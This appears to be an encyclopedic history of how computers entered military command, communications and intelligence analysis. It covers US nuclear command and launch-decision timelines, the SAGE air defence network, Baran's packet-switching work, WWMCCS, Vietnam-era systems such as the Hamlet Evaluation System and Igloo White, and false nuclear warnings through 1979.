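# The computerisation of military communications, command and intelligence analysis, from air defence computers to AI in nuclear command

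## What military command systems do and where computers enter

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander learns what is happening, decides what to do and directs forces. Armed forces did this work with maps, messengers, telephones and radios until the 1950s, when they began to give parts of it to computers. The first computers tracked aircraft and displayed them on screens. Later ones processed missile warnings and carried orders. Since about 2017, some have sorted intelligence and drafted plans using machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Computers have been part of nuclear command almost from the start. A false warning or mistaken assessment there could start a war, and people have very little time to notice that a machine is wrong.

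### The chain from sensor to order

The work of a military command system has seven steps: sense, transmit, combine, assess, decide, order and confirm. For example, a patrol sees vehicles on a road and radios a report to headquarters. A clerk there combines the report with a drone photograph and two earlier sightings, and an officer judges that the vehicles belong to an enemy supply column. The commander decides to shell the road and sends the target to an artillery unit. The patrol then watches where the shells land and reports back.

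Communications means transmitting information and carrying orders and confirmations; the patrol's situation report is an everyday example. Analysis means combining and assessing information, as when the clerk matches the sighting to the photograph. Militaries use the term data fusion for combining reports from several sensors or sources into one picture. Command means deciding and ordering, in this case the commander's choice to fire.

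The US Marine Corps's *The Nature of Command and Control* defines command as the exercise of authority and control as the feedback that lets the commander adjust. By that definition, a commander who hears nothing back has exercised command without control, so confirmation is important even though it comes last. The Marines also point out that one message can serve two purposes. For example, a call for fire asks the guns to fire and also informs headquarters of the enemy's position. Computers further blur the distinction between steps, because a message system that ranks reports by urgency or drops duplicates is doing some of the analysis.

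### Degrees of automation

A computer can be used at any link, and it can take over a little of the work or nearly all of it. In the most limited role it only calculates, such as working out where a missile will land from its track. Software does more when it filters, selecting which of many detections reach a person's screen. It can also recommend a course of action or a ranked list of options. Software that filters or recommends while a person still formally makes the decision is called a decision-support system. In the most extensive role, the machine acts without a person's approval.

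Two devices inside American nuclear weapons show the last distinction. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter on weapon safety in a U.S. Department of Defense handbook, describes a "command disablement system" that a person activates to wreck essential parts of a warhead, and an "active protection system" that does similar damage automatically when it senses tampering.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, list four jobs that American nuclear command has already automated. Algorithms merge raw sensor data and characterise possible threats. Other software tracks the readiness of the forces, shows leaders their options and the consequences, and composes the coded launch message once a person has decided. None of this software launches a weapon, and its work ranges from calculation to something close to recommendation.

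A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. The US government's 2022 review of its nuclear policy, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), promises to keep a human in the loop for every step essential to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, but leaves open what the human must do at those stages.

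Approval is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves everything the machine proposes still satisfies it. This raises the worry of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. Missed items are the harder problem where software filters information, because an officer can question a warning on the screen but not one that the software discarded.

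### Nuclear command, step by step

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the systems that warn of attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons, and carry the order. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, gives it five functions, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain:

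- situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on friendly and enemy forces
- planning: preparing and revising options for using the weapons
- decision-making: review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving them
- force direction: carrying out orders to execute, stop or disable
- force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces

The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the US nuclear command system has 250 component systems on the ground, in the air and in space. No one designed them as a whole. In March 2019 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Congress that he had not once lost contact with those forces in 27 months, and added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you." *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) reproduces the testimony.

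The first sign of a missile attack on the United States would be heat from the rockets' exhaust, which infrared satellites detect within about a minute of a large rocket's launch. Ground stations process the signal and send it to NORAD (the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado), Strategic Command in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Computers do much of the early correlation. People then call the sensor sites to check the automated displays, and the NORAD commander judges whether the data are valid.

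According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the next warning would come from radars at five sites in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which have a range of about 3,000 miles and would detect intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes after launch. They provide the second detection required by dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics must both report an attack before anyone believes it. A fault or an effect of sunlight that causes a false alarm in an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

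How strictly this requirement applies is less clear than the definition suggests. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. But in the minute-by-minute timeline in Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), officers notify the president between minutes 4 and 9 if their confidence is medium or high, before the radars have detected anything. Knight-Boyle also allows that a president might order a launch before the radar data arrive. The second sensor system probably raises the confidence officers express without delaying their call to the White House.

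That call opens an emergency conference. Officers add more senior people as the evidence gets stronger, or bring in the president at once if the attack looks massive. Up to a dozen or so advisers may join, though Blair notes that some fail to get on the line in time, both in exercises and in real events. If the president wants to discuss striking back, the Pentagon command centre convenes a formal decision conference. A military aide is always near the president with a briefcase, the "football", containing a short list of prepared strikes. The president may choose one, ask for something else if time allows, or do nothing, and doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

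To give the order, the president must first prove their identity by reading a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit", which cannot itself launch weapons. The command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a coded text reportedly about 150 characters long that contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.

Launch crews compare the authentication codes with sealed ones in their safes. For land-based missiles, five two-officer crews share control of a squadron of 50. At the set time, the two officers in each crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other three crews refused. They can launch within about two minutes of the crews receiving the order, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

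### How many minutes are left

The haste comes mainly from the option to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. US officials usually speak of "launch under attack", which Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, defines as firing American land-based missiles after Russian missiles have left the ground but before they destroy their targets. The National Security Archive (2019) published part of a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. The option entered the war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

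A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes. This is how Blair divides them:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs threat and options |
| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles; computers update predicted targets |
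| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and authenticates |
| 18–20 | The command centre formats and sends the message |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate, target and unlock |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

About ten minutes pass before the president can start to deliberate, and the last ten before impact are needed for carrying out a launch order. That leaves seven minutes to decide, and radar evidence is still arriving for most of that time.

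The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give the president less than ten minutes to decide, Lewis allows "at best 2-3 minutes", and Reagan wrote of six. These estimates must differ largely because they count different things as overhead. A 1975 RAND study in the National Security Archive collection estimated that Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If that held for the whole force, the president could wait until minute 20.

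A submarine firing from near the American coast would leave the president much less time to decide. The Congressional Research Service says such missiles might arrive in half the time, or roughly 15 minutes. Blair's steps before and after deliberation take 20 minutes in total. To launch the silo missiles by minute 15, the president would have to give the order by minute 5, and in Blair's timeline may not yet have heard of the attack. With the RAND figure, the deadline moves to minute 8, which leaves at most four minutes to decide, without allowing time for a briefing. These estimates are rough, since coastal radars would detect a nearby launch sooner and officers would presumably skip steps, but the president would still be unlikely to have more than a few minutes.

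The deadline applies only to silo missiles and to a command system that might not survive the first explosions. In Blair's own timeline, American submarines start firing at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers follow hours later, so a president willing to lose the silos can wait. Critics of launch on warning therefore want to drop the option, and point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders of the option answer that the president is free to delay anyway, and that no adviser is likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

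Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, favour keeping the ability to fire promptly. They argue that it complicates an enemy's planning, and they would instead relieve the time pressure through forces and communications that can survive an attack, better-rehearsed advisers, earlier warning, and clearer displays for the president. They consider an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time. That seems right, because such an attack threatens the decision-maker as well as the weapons, and surviving submarines do not help if nobody can send them an order.

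The time budget also explains much of the appeal of computers here. Software can shorten the 20 minutes of overhead, which could give the president more time to decide, but people spend some of those 20 minutes checking the computers.

### Always and never

Officers and weapon designers sum up what they want from the system as "always/never". A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and never detonate otherwise. The two requirements conflict, because each extra lock is another part that can fail in a war.

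The United States relies on duplication for the "always" half. If the Pentagon centre is lost, Strategic Command or an airborne command post can send the order, and one type of aircraft can launch the silo missiles itself. Strategic Command also has the armed services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid message and complete every step in time. It rates some radio links green at 99 per cent connectivity and red below 96. Hayes objects that when planners calculate the probability that a warhead will reach its target, they leave out the services' estimate and assume that a valid order has got through.

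The "never" half starts with the two-person rule, which requires at least two cleared and trained people wherever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. Designers sometimes built the same idea into the hardware. On the Titan II missile, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

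A permissive action link is a device in or on the weapon system that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Missile and bomber crews receive the codes they need only with the emergency action message. A switch deeper in the warhead responds only to a unique pattern of electrical pulses signalling human intent. The Department of Defense forbids storing that pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before the enabling and arming signals arrive must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions.

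These are strong protections against theft, accident and a rogue crew, but not against a president who has been misinformed. If the sensors, or the software that merges their reports, show an attack that is not happening and the president believes it, the order that follows is genuine, so the codes match, both officers confirm this, and the locks open as designed.

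## Air defence computers and the first command networks, 1951–1979

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the first large computer system to merge sensor reports for military commanders. The US Air Force built it in the 1950s to track Soviet bombers and direct fighters and missiles against them. The project began after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited an American radar station and found equipment left over from the Second World War and operators with little training. The Air Force then put him in charge of a committee on air defence.

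MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory to carry out the committee's plan. According to the laboratory's history of the project, a low-flying bomber could slip between widely spaced radars because radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon. The bomber would need to fly low for only about a tenth of its journey. In 1950 the only remedy was to place many radars close together, which required a way to combine all their reports while the bombers were still in the air.

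Computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot when he asked for a machine that could do this. He found one at MIT, where Jay Forrester's group had begun building a computer named Whirlwind to run a flight simulator for the Navy. Whirlwind worked in real time, responding to data as they arrived. In September 1950 a radar at Hanscom Field, near Boston, sent its readings down a telephone line to Whirlwind, and a passing aircraft appeared on the computer's screen. The computer's weak point was its memory, which failed every two hours on average. Forrester replaced it with grids of tiny magnetic rings, and the average time between failures rose to two weeks.

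Air Force leaders disagreed about the value of this work. McMullen's official history, *The Birth of SAGE*, reports claims that the radar network under construction in 1950 would stop between 5 and 30 per cent of an attacking force. Scientists who met in the summer of 1952 thought that a concentrated effort and some luck in the laboratory might raise the figure to 60 or 70 per cent. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defence stopping 25 per cent was already highly capable and that the money would be better spent on the bomber force. The general in charge of air defence preferred a less automated design from the University of Michigan for the near term. According to Rozee's *The Air Force Goes Digital* (2015), many in the Air Force did not trust a digital machine. The service's research command nevertheless chose the MIT design in May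 1953, and a Soviet thermonuclear test that August seems to have ended the resistance inside the Eisenhower administration.

### How SAGE worked

The process began at the radar station, where a digitising machine examined 16 successive sweeps of the beam, worked out where an echo started and stopped, and took the centre as the aircraft's position. It sent that position, to within a quarter of a mile, over an ordinary voice telephone line.

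The line ran to a direction centre, a four-storey concrete block that housed an IBM computer, the AN/FSQ-7. Up to ten radars fed each centre. The computer joined an aircraft's successive positions into a track showing its course and speed, and combined the tracks into a single picture of the sky. More than 100 operator stations displayed parts of that picture.

The next step was to identify each aircraft. Airliners filed flight plans, so a track that matched a plan belonged to a known aircraft. Reporters who visited the centre at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey during a 1961 exercise watched operators point an aluminium light gun at each blip and squeeze the trigger to mark it P for pending. The letter then changed to F for a friendly aircraft or K for a "faker", an American bomber simulating a Soviet one. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* gives the computer's capacity as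 400 aircraft at once.

When a track was hostile, the centre alerted the air bases and missile batteries best placed to respond. The computer kept updating the target's position and worked out where to steer the fighters. At first controllers read the steering instructions to pilots by radio. Engineers later added a digital link in which all fighters listened on the same frequency and each message carried the address of its intended aircraft. After the fight, crews reported the result so that the centre could decide whether to send more fighters. Missiles were the second line of defence.

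SAGE did the calculating and much of the filtering, while officers decided what to attack. Each AN/FSQ-7 weighed 250 tons, contained 49,000 vacuum tubes and drew three megawatts. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by one of SAGE's engineers, explains that every centre had two computers to keep the system running. The working one continually copied essential data to a magnetic drum, from which the other could take over. Both were out of action at the same time for less than four hours a year.

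The first SAGE centre opened at McGuire on 1 July 1958, and the network was complete in 1963. Lincoln Laboratory counts 24 direction centres, three combat centres that supervised them, and hundreds of radars. It also reports that SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the war for about $2 billion.

### Jamming, low flying and missiles

A radar detects an aircraft by its faint echo, but the aircraft can drown out that echo by transmitting on the same frequency. The operator then sees a bright line, or strobe, from the centre of the screen to the edge. The strobe shows the jammer's direction but not its distance. Aircraft can also drop chaff, strips of metallised material that produce false echoes.

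SAGE's engineers could locate a single jammer because strobes from two radars cross at the aircraft. But if two radars each see *n* jammers, the strobes can cross in as many as *n*² places, of which only *n* are aircraft, so ten bombers may produce 90 ghosts. Jacobs recalls that one remedy was to track each crossing and discard those that moved as no aircraft could. A more powerful technique compared the jamming noise received at two sites, but it cost too much to install.

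The first trials also made the radars seem more resistant to jamming than they were. Engineers fitted a jammer to a B-47 bomber and took some time to realise that the jammer's antenna was sending most of its energy at the ground.

Les Earnest, who designed the consoles for the officers directing interceptors, was blunter in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lester D. “Les” Earnest* (2013). Early on, he had asked a colleague how the programs handled jamming, which filled the screen with hundreds of returns, and learned that "the system didn't really work". This is one engineer's recollection decades later, but the command that operated SAGE recorded much the same problem at the time.

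NORAD's secret history of its efforts against jamming opens with mock raids in October 1956 and January 1957, when Strategic Air Command bombers flew through the defences using new jammers and random drops of chaff. The jamming and chaff blanked out radars completely and virtually ended controlled interceptions. The raids came before the first SAGE centre opened, but SAGE's computers received their radar data by telephone line and could not recover echoes that the radars had lost. Tests in 1958 showed that modified radars could resist jamming, and the Air Force planned a new family of radars on widely separated frequencies at 175 sites. Budget cuts reduced the plan to 56 search radars, and crews had installed 20 of them by the end of 1962.

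NORAD's most careful test of SAGE against jamming was Deep River, a series of 12 mock raids in 1961 and 1962 by 30 to 40 bombers each. Its verdict on how well SAGE could follow a moderate-sized force at high altitude depended on what the bombers did:

| Conditions | SAGE surveillance |
|---|---|
| No jamming | Practically 100 per cent effective |
| Moderate jamming with chaff | Slightly impaired |
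| Heavy barrage from modern jamming tubes | Seriously impaired |
| Either kind of jamming plus evasive manoeuvres | Degraded further |

Low-flying bombers were harder to defend against than high-flying ones. In October 1961 the exercise Sky Shield II grounded civil aviation across the United States and Canada for 12 hours while bombers made mock attacks from several directions. NORAD kept the results secret until 1997. According to Smithsonian magazine, nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection, and 40 per cent of the aircraft that radar did detect later escaped tracking. SAGE tracked less than a third of the mileage flown within radar coverage. Chaff, the cheapest countermeasure, forced operators to go back to tracking by hand. The defenders would have intercepted at most a quarter of the bombers.

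NORAD's commander, General Laurence Kuter, protested that flight-safety rules had distorted the results. His objection was reasonable, but several of the distortions favoured the defence. Nobody simulated nuclear explosions, and NORAD conceded that real attackers would fly lower. The interception rate of one in four was also the rate Vandenberg had considered highly capable before the country paid for SAGE. NORAD expected about 200 Soviet bombers in a first attack, so about 150 would have got through at that rate.

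Johnson (2025) finds in *Operation Sky Shield* that the exercises also showed the attackers, Strategic Air Command, that their high-altitude formations were vulnerable, and pushed them towards using single aircraft flying low. SAGE was therefore probably a serious obstacle to the raid its designers had imagined in 1950, but a weak one to the raid a competent enemy would have flown ten years later.

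SAGE could not stop ballistic missiles, which had already replaced bombers as the main threat by the time the network was fully operational, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. By then the Department of Defense had refused to pay for upgrades. Some sites stayed in service until 1982 because they were still needed to check aircraft approaching the continent against their flight plans.

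### Baran's network and what became of it

Missiles also threatened the communications that any response would depend on. American long-distance calls passed through a hierarchy of switching centres, and a few warheads aimed at those centres could have cut off undamaged forces. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, the research institute that advised the Air Force, worked on a network with no centre to destroy. He set out the design in *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964).

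Baran measured survivability as the share of all stations that survive an attack and can still reach the largest connected group of survivors. He asked how that share depends on redundancy, the ratio of links to stations in a very large network. The minimum ratio is 1, as in a chain, where losing one station cuts the line in two. A square grid, in which every station connects to four neighbours, has a ratio of 2, because two stations share each link. With six neighbours per station the ratio is 3, and with eight it is 4.

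His computer simulation laid out an array of stations, destroyed some at random, and checked which of the rest could still reach one another. If an attack destroys each station with probability *p*, even a perfect network can keep no more than 1 − *p* of its stations connected on average, or 70 per cent when *p* is 30 per cent. Networks with low redundancy broke into disconnected groups under light attack. Those with a redundancy of 3 or 4 came close to the limit, and a surviving station had a very good chance of reaching all the other survivors.

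This meant that moderate duplication would be enough. The result depended on stations failing independently, so they had to be far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy two.

A dense mesh offers many routes, and the network had to choose among them without a central controller. Baran proposed cutting every message, including digitised speech, into blocks of a standard format, each carrying its own address. A station would store an arriving block, read its address, and pass it along whichever working link then looked quickest. If that link failed, the next block would take another. Boehm and Baran (1964) simulated this method, called "hot-potato routing" in the title of their paper in *On Distributed Communications*. The switches could be simple and individually unreliable because the reliability came from the mesh as a whole.

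RAND's *Recommendation to the Air Staff* (1965) urged the Air Force to develop Baran's network. According to figures reproduced in Living Internet's *Paul Baran Invents Packet Switching*, the plan would have cost $23.7 million by the end of final testing, and the Air Force could have stopped at several earlier points. The Air Force never built the network. The work would have gone to the Defense Communications Agency. Baran doubted that the agency understood digital technology and preferred to wait rather than see the work done badly.

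Another part of the Defense Department, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, opened ARPANET in 1969 so that researchers could use one another's computers. The network later grew into the internet. Its designers adopted addressed blocks and store-and-forward routing, drawing on the work of Baran and of Donald Davies in Britain. Davies had reached the same idea independently and named the blocks packets.

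ARPANET did not use Baran's mesh design and was not built to survive a nuclear war. A typical site had two or three lines to other sites. By Baran's measure that is a redundancy of 1 to 1.5, about the level at which his simulated networks broke up under light attack.

The military nevertheless began to rely on ARPANET. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational users to a separate unclassified network, MILNET, and left ARPANET to the researchers. The military had adopted Baran's method of moving data, but without the dense connections that were supposed to let a network survive an attack.

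### The World Wide Military Command and Control System

Radar stations and direction centres served only air defence. In 1962 the Defense Department set out to connect the president with forces everywhere through the World Wide Military Command and Control System, or WWMCCS, which officers pronounced "wimex". *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), says the system was meant to give the president and the secretary of defense a means to receive warning and intelligence, assign missions and direct forces.

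During the 1960s, WWMCCS was a loose federation of 158 computer systems at 81 locations, running 30 different sets of general-purpose software, according to GAO's *Problems Associated With the Worldwide Military Command and Control System* (1979). Each command had bought its own equipment, and two headquarters could hold the same information but be unable to exchange it because their formats were incompatible.

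Poor communications kept orders from reaching an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, on 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. The ship was sailing off the Sinai coast, and hours before it was attacked, senior headquarters had sent clear messages ordering it farther from the fighting. Relay stations delayed some of them and misrouted others, including to the Philippines. None reached the ship in time, and nobody at the top learned of the failure soon enough to use another route. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the ship, killing 34 Americans. A congressional subcommittee later called the episode "one of the most incredible failures of communications" in the Defense Department's history.

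In the early 1970s the Defense Department replaced the mixture with standard computers from Honeywell. The new machines suited batch processing, in which a computer works through a queue of jobs and delivers each result when it is ready. But a commander in a crisis needs to ask a question, read the answer and ask another. GAO auditors traced the main trouble to circuits that the manufacturer had not designed for this kind of exchange. They added that the operating system suited a single site and that the database software had inherited the same limits.

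The department also began using ARPANET's technology to link the computers. In a 1977 exercise that connected the system to several regional commands, an average of only 38 per cent of attempts to send messages succeeded. Users who expect most attempts to fail will telephone instead, so the expensive network is of little use in the kind of emergency that justified building it.

At the end of 1979 GAO told Congress that the WWMCCS computer programme was poorly managed and did not respond to operational needs, and recommended that Congress consider withholding its funds. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1980) records that the Defense Department objected to the criticism and Honeywell agreed with it. Honeywell's agreement carries some weight because the machines at fault were its own, though the company may also have hoped to sell replacements. By then the standard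 machines had been installed at NORAD's warning centre, where computer failures in 1979 and 1980 produced false reports of missile attack. WWMCCS remained in use until a successor replaced it in 1996.

### Scoring villages in Vietnam

In Vietnam, the US military used computers to assess whether it was winning, a vaguer task than handling aircraft tracks and orders, as SAGE and WWMCCS did. The war had no front line whose movement could show progress, and success depended largely on whether the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside.

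The Hamlet Evaluation System, which ran from 1967 to 1973, tried to measure security and development every month in some 12,000 South Vietnamese hamlets. American officers advising each district made the assessments. In the first version, they graded each hamlet from A to E on 18 indicators, nine on security and nine on development, and the average became the hamlet's grade. A hamlet under Viet Cong control received a V. Computers compiled the grades into tables and maps, and officials could then announce what percentage of the population was secure.

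Averaging made it easy for the adviser to produce any grade he liked, so a revised version from 1970 asked fixed questions and left the grading to a computer. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* lists a program named "Bayesian Score". A Bayesian method starts with a probability for each possible grade and revises it after every answer, based on how common that answer is for hamlets of that grade. For example, if night attacks are rare in secure hamlets, one reported attack makes a grade of A less likely without ruling it out.

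This arithmetic could not improve the advisers' answers. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, describes them as "embodied sensors" whose impressions the system turned into machine-readable data. Warnock (2019), an adviser in 1972, recalls in *Bill Warnock’s War Story # 6* that the questionnaire asked about friendly artillery fire near each hamlet, and that the answer was always an off-the-cuff "No". He eventually had his sergeant draw a 1,000-metre circle around every hamlet centre on the map so that the team could check.

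A visit to a hamlet graded B, which was supposed to mean fairly secure, troubled him more. He went with a medical team and learned that the Viet Cong also provided medical care there after dark. Only two members of the local defence force had weapons, because the villagers trusted nobody else with them. The adviser saw the hamlet on a short daytime visit, and the system had no good way to record who governed it at night.

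This is one man's memory of one district, but doubts were widespread. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) calls the system highly controversial even at the time. Army researchers compared advisers' grades with those given by villagers and hamlet chiefs, and investigated whether advisers cared more about showing progress than about reporting reality. According to Hunt's *New Directions*, the Nixon White House thought the findings vague and ambiguous, and knew that claims based on them met with scepticism.

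The data still had some value. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later statistical analysis, found that killings of civilians varied with the degree of control each side held, as theories of civil war predict. Random grades would not have produced that pattern, though an adviser who lowered a hamlet's grade after hearing of a killing would have created some of it himself. A large data set can show how control and violence are related across thousands of hamlets even if it is noisy. Measuring small monthly changes in a national percentage is harder, but officials used the data to report such changes to an audience that wanted the number to rise.

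### Counting trucks in Laos

Igloo White was closer to SAGE in design. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South by truck along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had lost confidence in bombing the North and adopted a Harvard law professor's proposal for a barrier against infiltration. The plan grew into electronic surveillance of the trail. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors for it, according to Correll's *Igloo White*.

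The system became operational in late 1967 and had three parts, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Sensors on the ground picked up vibration, sound or the electrical noise of an engine's ignition. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM mainframes there processed the signals. Analysts looked for sensors triggered in sequence along a road, because the order and timing gave a convoy's direction and speed. The centre could then predict where the trucks would be and tell commanders, who sent attack aircraft.

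This worked fairly well for detection, and operators found ways to improve it. They could switch on a microphone remotely to listen for trucks. They heard trucks about 6 per cent of the time when they chose microphones at random, but half the time when they waited until a nearby ignition detector had reported activity. Weather and lightning still set off some of the sensors.

Bomb damage was hard to verify because Washington did not allow large numbers of American ground troops into neutral Laos, where they could have counted wrecks. Aircrews reported what they thought they had hit, usually at night and under fire. In the dry season of 1970–71 the Air Force claimed more than 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged, which exceeded estimates of the number North Vietnam possessed. Reconnaissance flights found far too few wrecks to support such claims, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck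 Eater" came out before dawn to consume the rest. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency discounted the claims heavily.

No reliable count of confirmed kills exists to check the claims against. Some of the missing wrecks must have been trucks that drivers repaired or towed away, but enough supplies still reached the South for a major offensive in 1972. Igloo White had automated the first steps from sensor to order, but confirming kills remained guesswork. The precise sensor data made the whole account look more exact than it was.

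### Trust in the numbers

The historian Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996) gives the best-known explanation for why armed forces kept building such systems. It argues that Cold War planners came to see the globe as a closed system, which people at a central console could monitor and control if they had enough sensors and computing power. SAGE was the first system to put this idea into practice. In Edwards's view, its military weakness mattered less than its appeal, because it seemed to offer control over a danger that nobody could really control. Igloo White applied the same idea in the jungle, at a cost he puts near $1 billion a year, and commanders who saw the war as lights on a display had little reason to doubt what they saw.

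The thesis fits Igloo White well and helps to explain why programmes continued despite known failures. It fits the early history of SAGE less well. Vandenberg wanted bombers, air defence officers backed the less automated rival, and civilian scientists and politicians frightened by Soviet tests pressed for the computer. Thomas Hughes's *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998) presents SAGE as an achievement in managing a vast engineering project and gives much less attention to ideology.

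The people closest to the data often trusted them least. Earnest doubted SAGE, Warnock doubted his own reports, and NORAD documented its vulnerability to jamming in detail, then classified the findings. People further from the data believed them more, or at least found belief more useful. Officials at a budget hearing or presidential briefing need one figure for bombers stopped, hamlets secured or trucks destroyed, and the doubts about that figure tend to disappear as it passes between headquarters. Sincere faith in computers probably mattered less than Edwards suggests, because an official who privately distrusted a number might still have had no other to give.

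## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1960–1995

Between 1960 and 1995, warning systems in the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia falsely reported nuclear attacks several times. The causes in the five best-known cases were the Moon, test software, a computer chip, sunlight on clouds and a scientific rocket. Nobody fired a weapon in any of these cases, and people still disagree about how much the safeguards contributed to that outcome.

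### How often the alarm went off

Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared satellite, so a detector sensitive enough to pick up every launch will also pick up many of them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counted these other detections. The two senators had investigated the warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

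Four command posts judged warnings together: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon command centre, and its alternate in Maryland. When something looked odd, they conferred by telephone. Duty officers compared what they saw in a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started early steps to help forces survive. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

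| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers thus considered a possible threat to the continent about every four days. Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects, and computers caused the other two. On 3 October 1979 a rocket body falling out of orbit showed up on a radar on the Oregon coast as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four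 submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### The Moon over Thule, 1960

The first of the five false alarms came on 5 October 1960, when a new radar at Thule in Greenland, used to detect missiles coming over the North Pole, picked up echoes from the Moon. A radar measures distance by timing echoes, and an echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent out more pulses, so the echo can look like that of a later pulse returning from something much closer.

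Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a broadcast that re-created the night of the alarm, reports that more than a hundred unknown objects seemed to be crossing the pole towards the United States. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, adds that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. That figure could only account for causes the designers had considered, which did not include the Moon.

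The alarm went no further than the military commands. The computers showed no launch point for the objects and no predicted impact points, and NORAD's commander decided that this was not an attack. In *Television Actuals*, staff consider advising Washington to retaliate, but the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), drawing on a once top-secret official history, says officers quickly understood that the alarm was false. The Archive's account is more credible because it comes from a study written for the military rather than from a television drama.

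### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD was testing its new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet strike, and the simulated data had got into the live warning display.

NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that his investigators had failed to reproduce the fault after four months of work. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded the wrong tape, and many accounts still repeat this.

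NORAD alerted its interceptors and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard. Officers then contacted the radar sites, which were detecting no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also credits the low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union at the time, which made some officers sceptical from the start.

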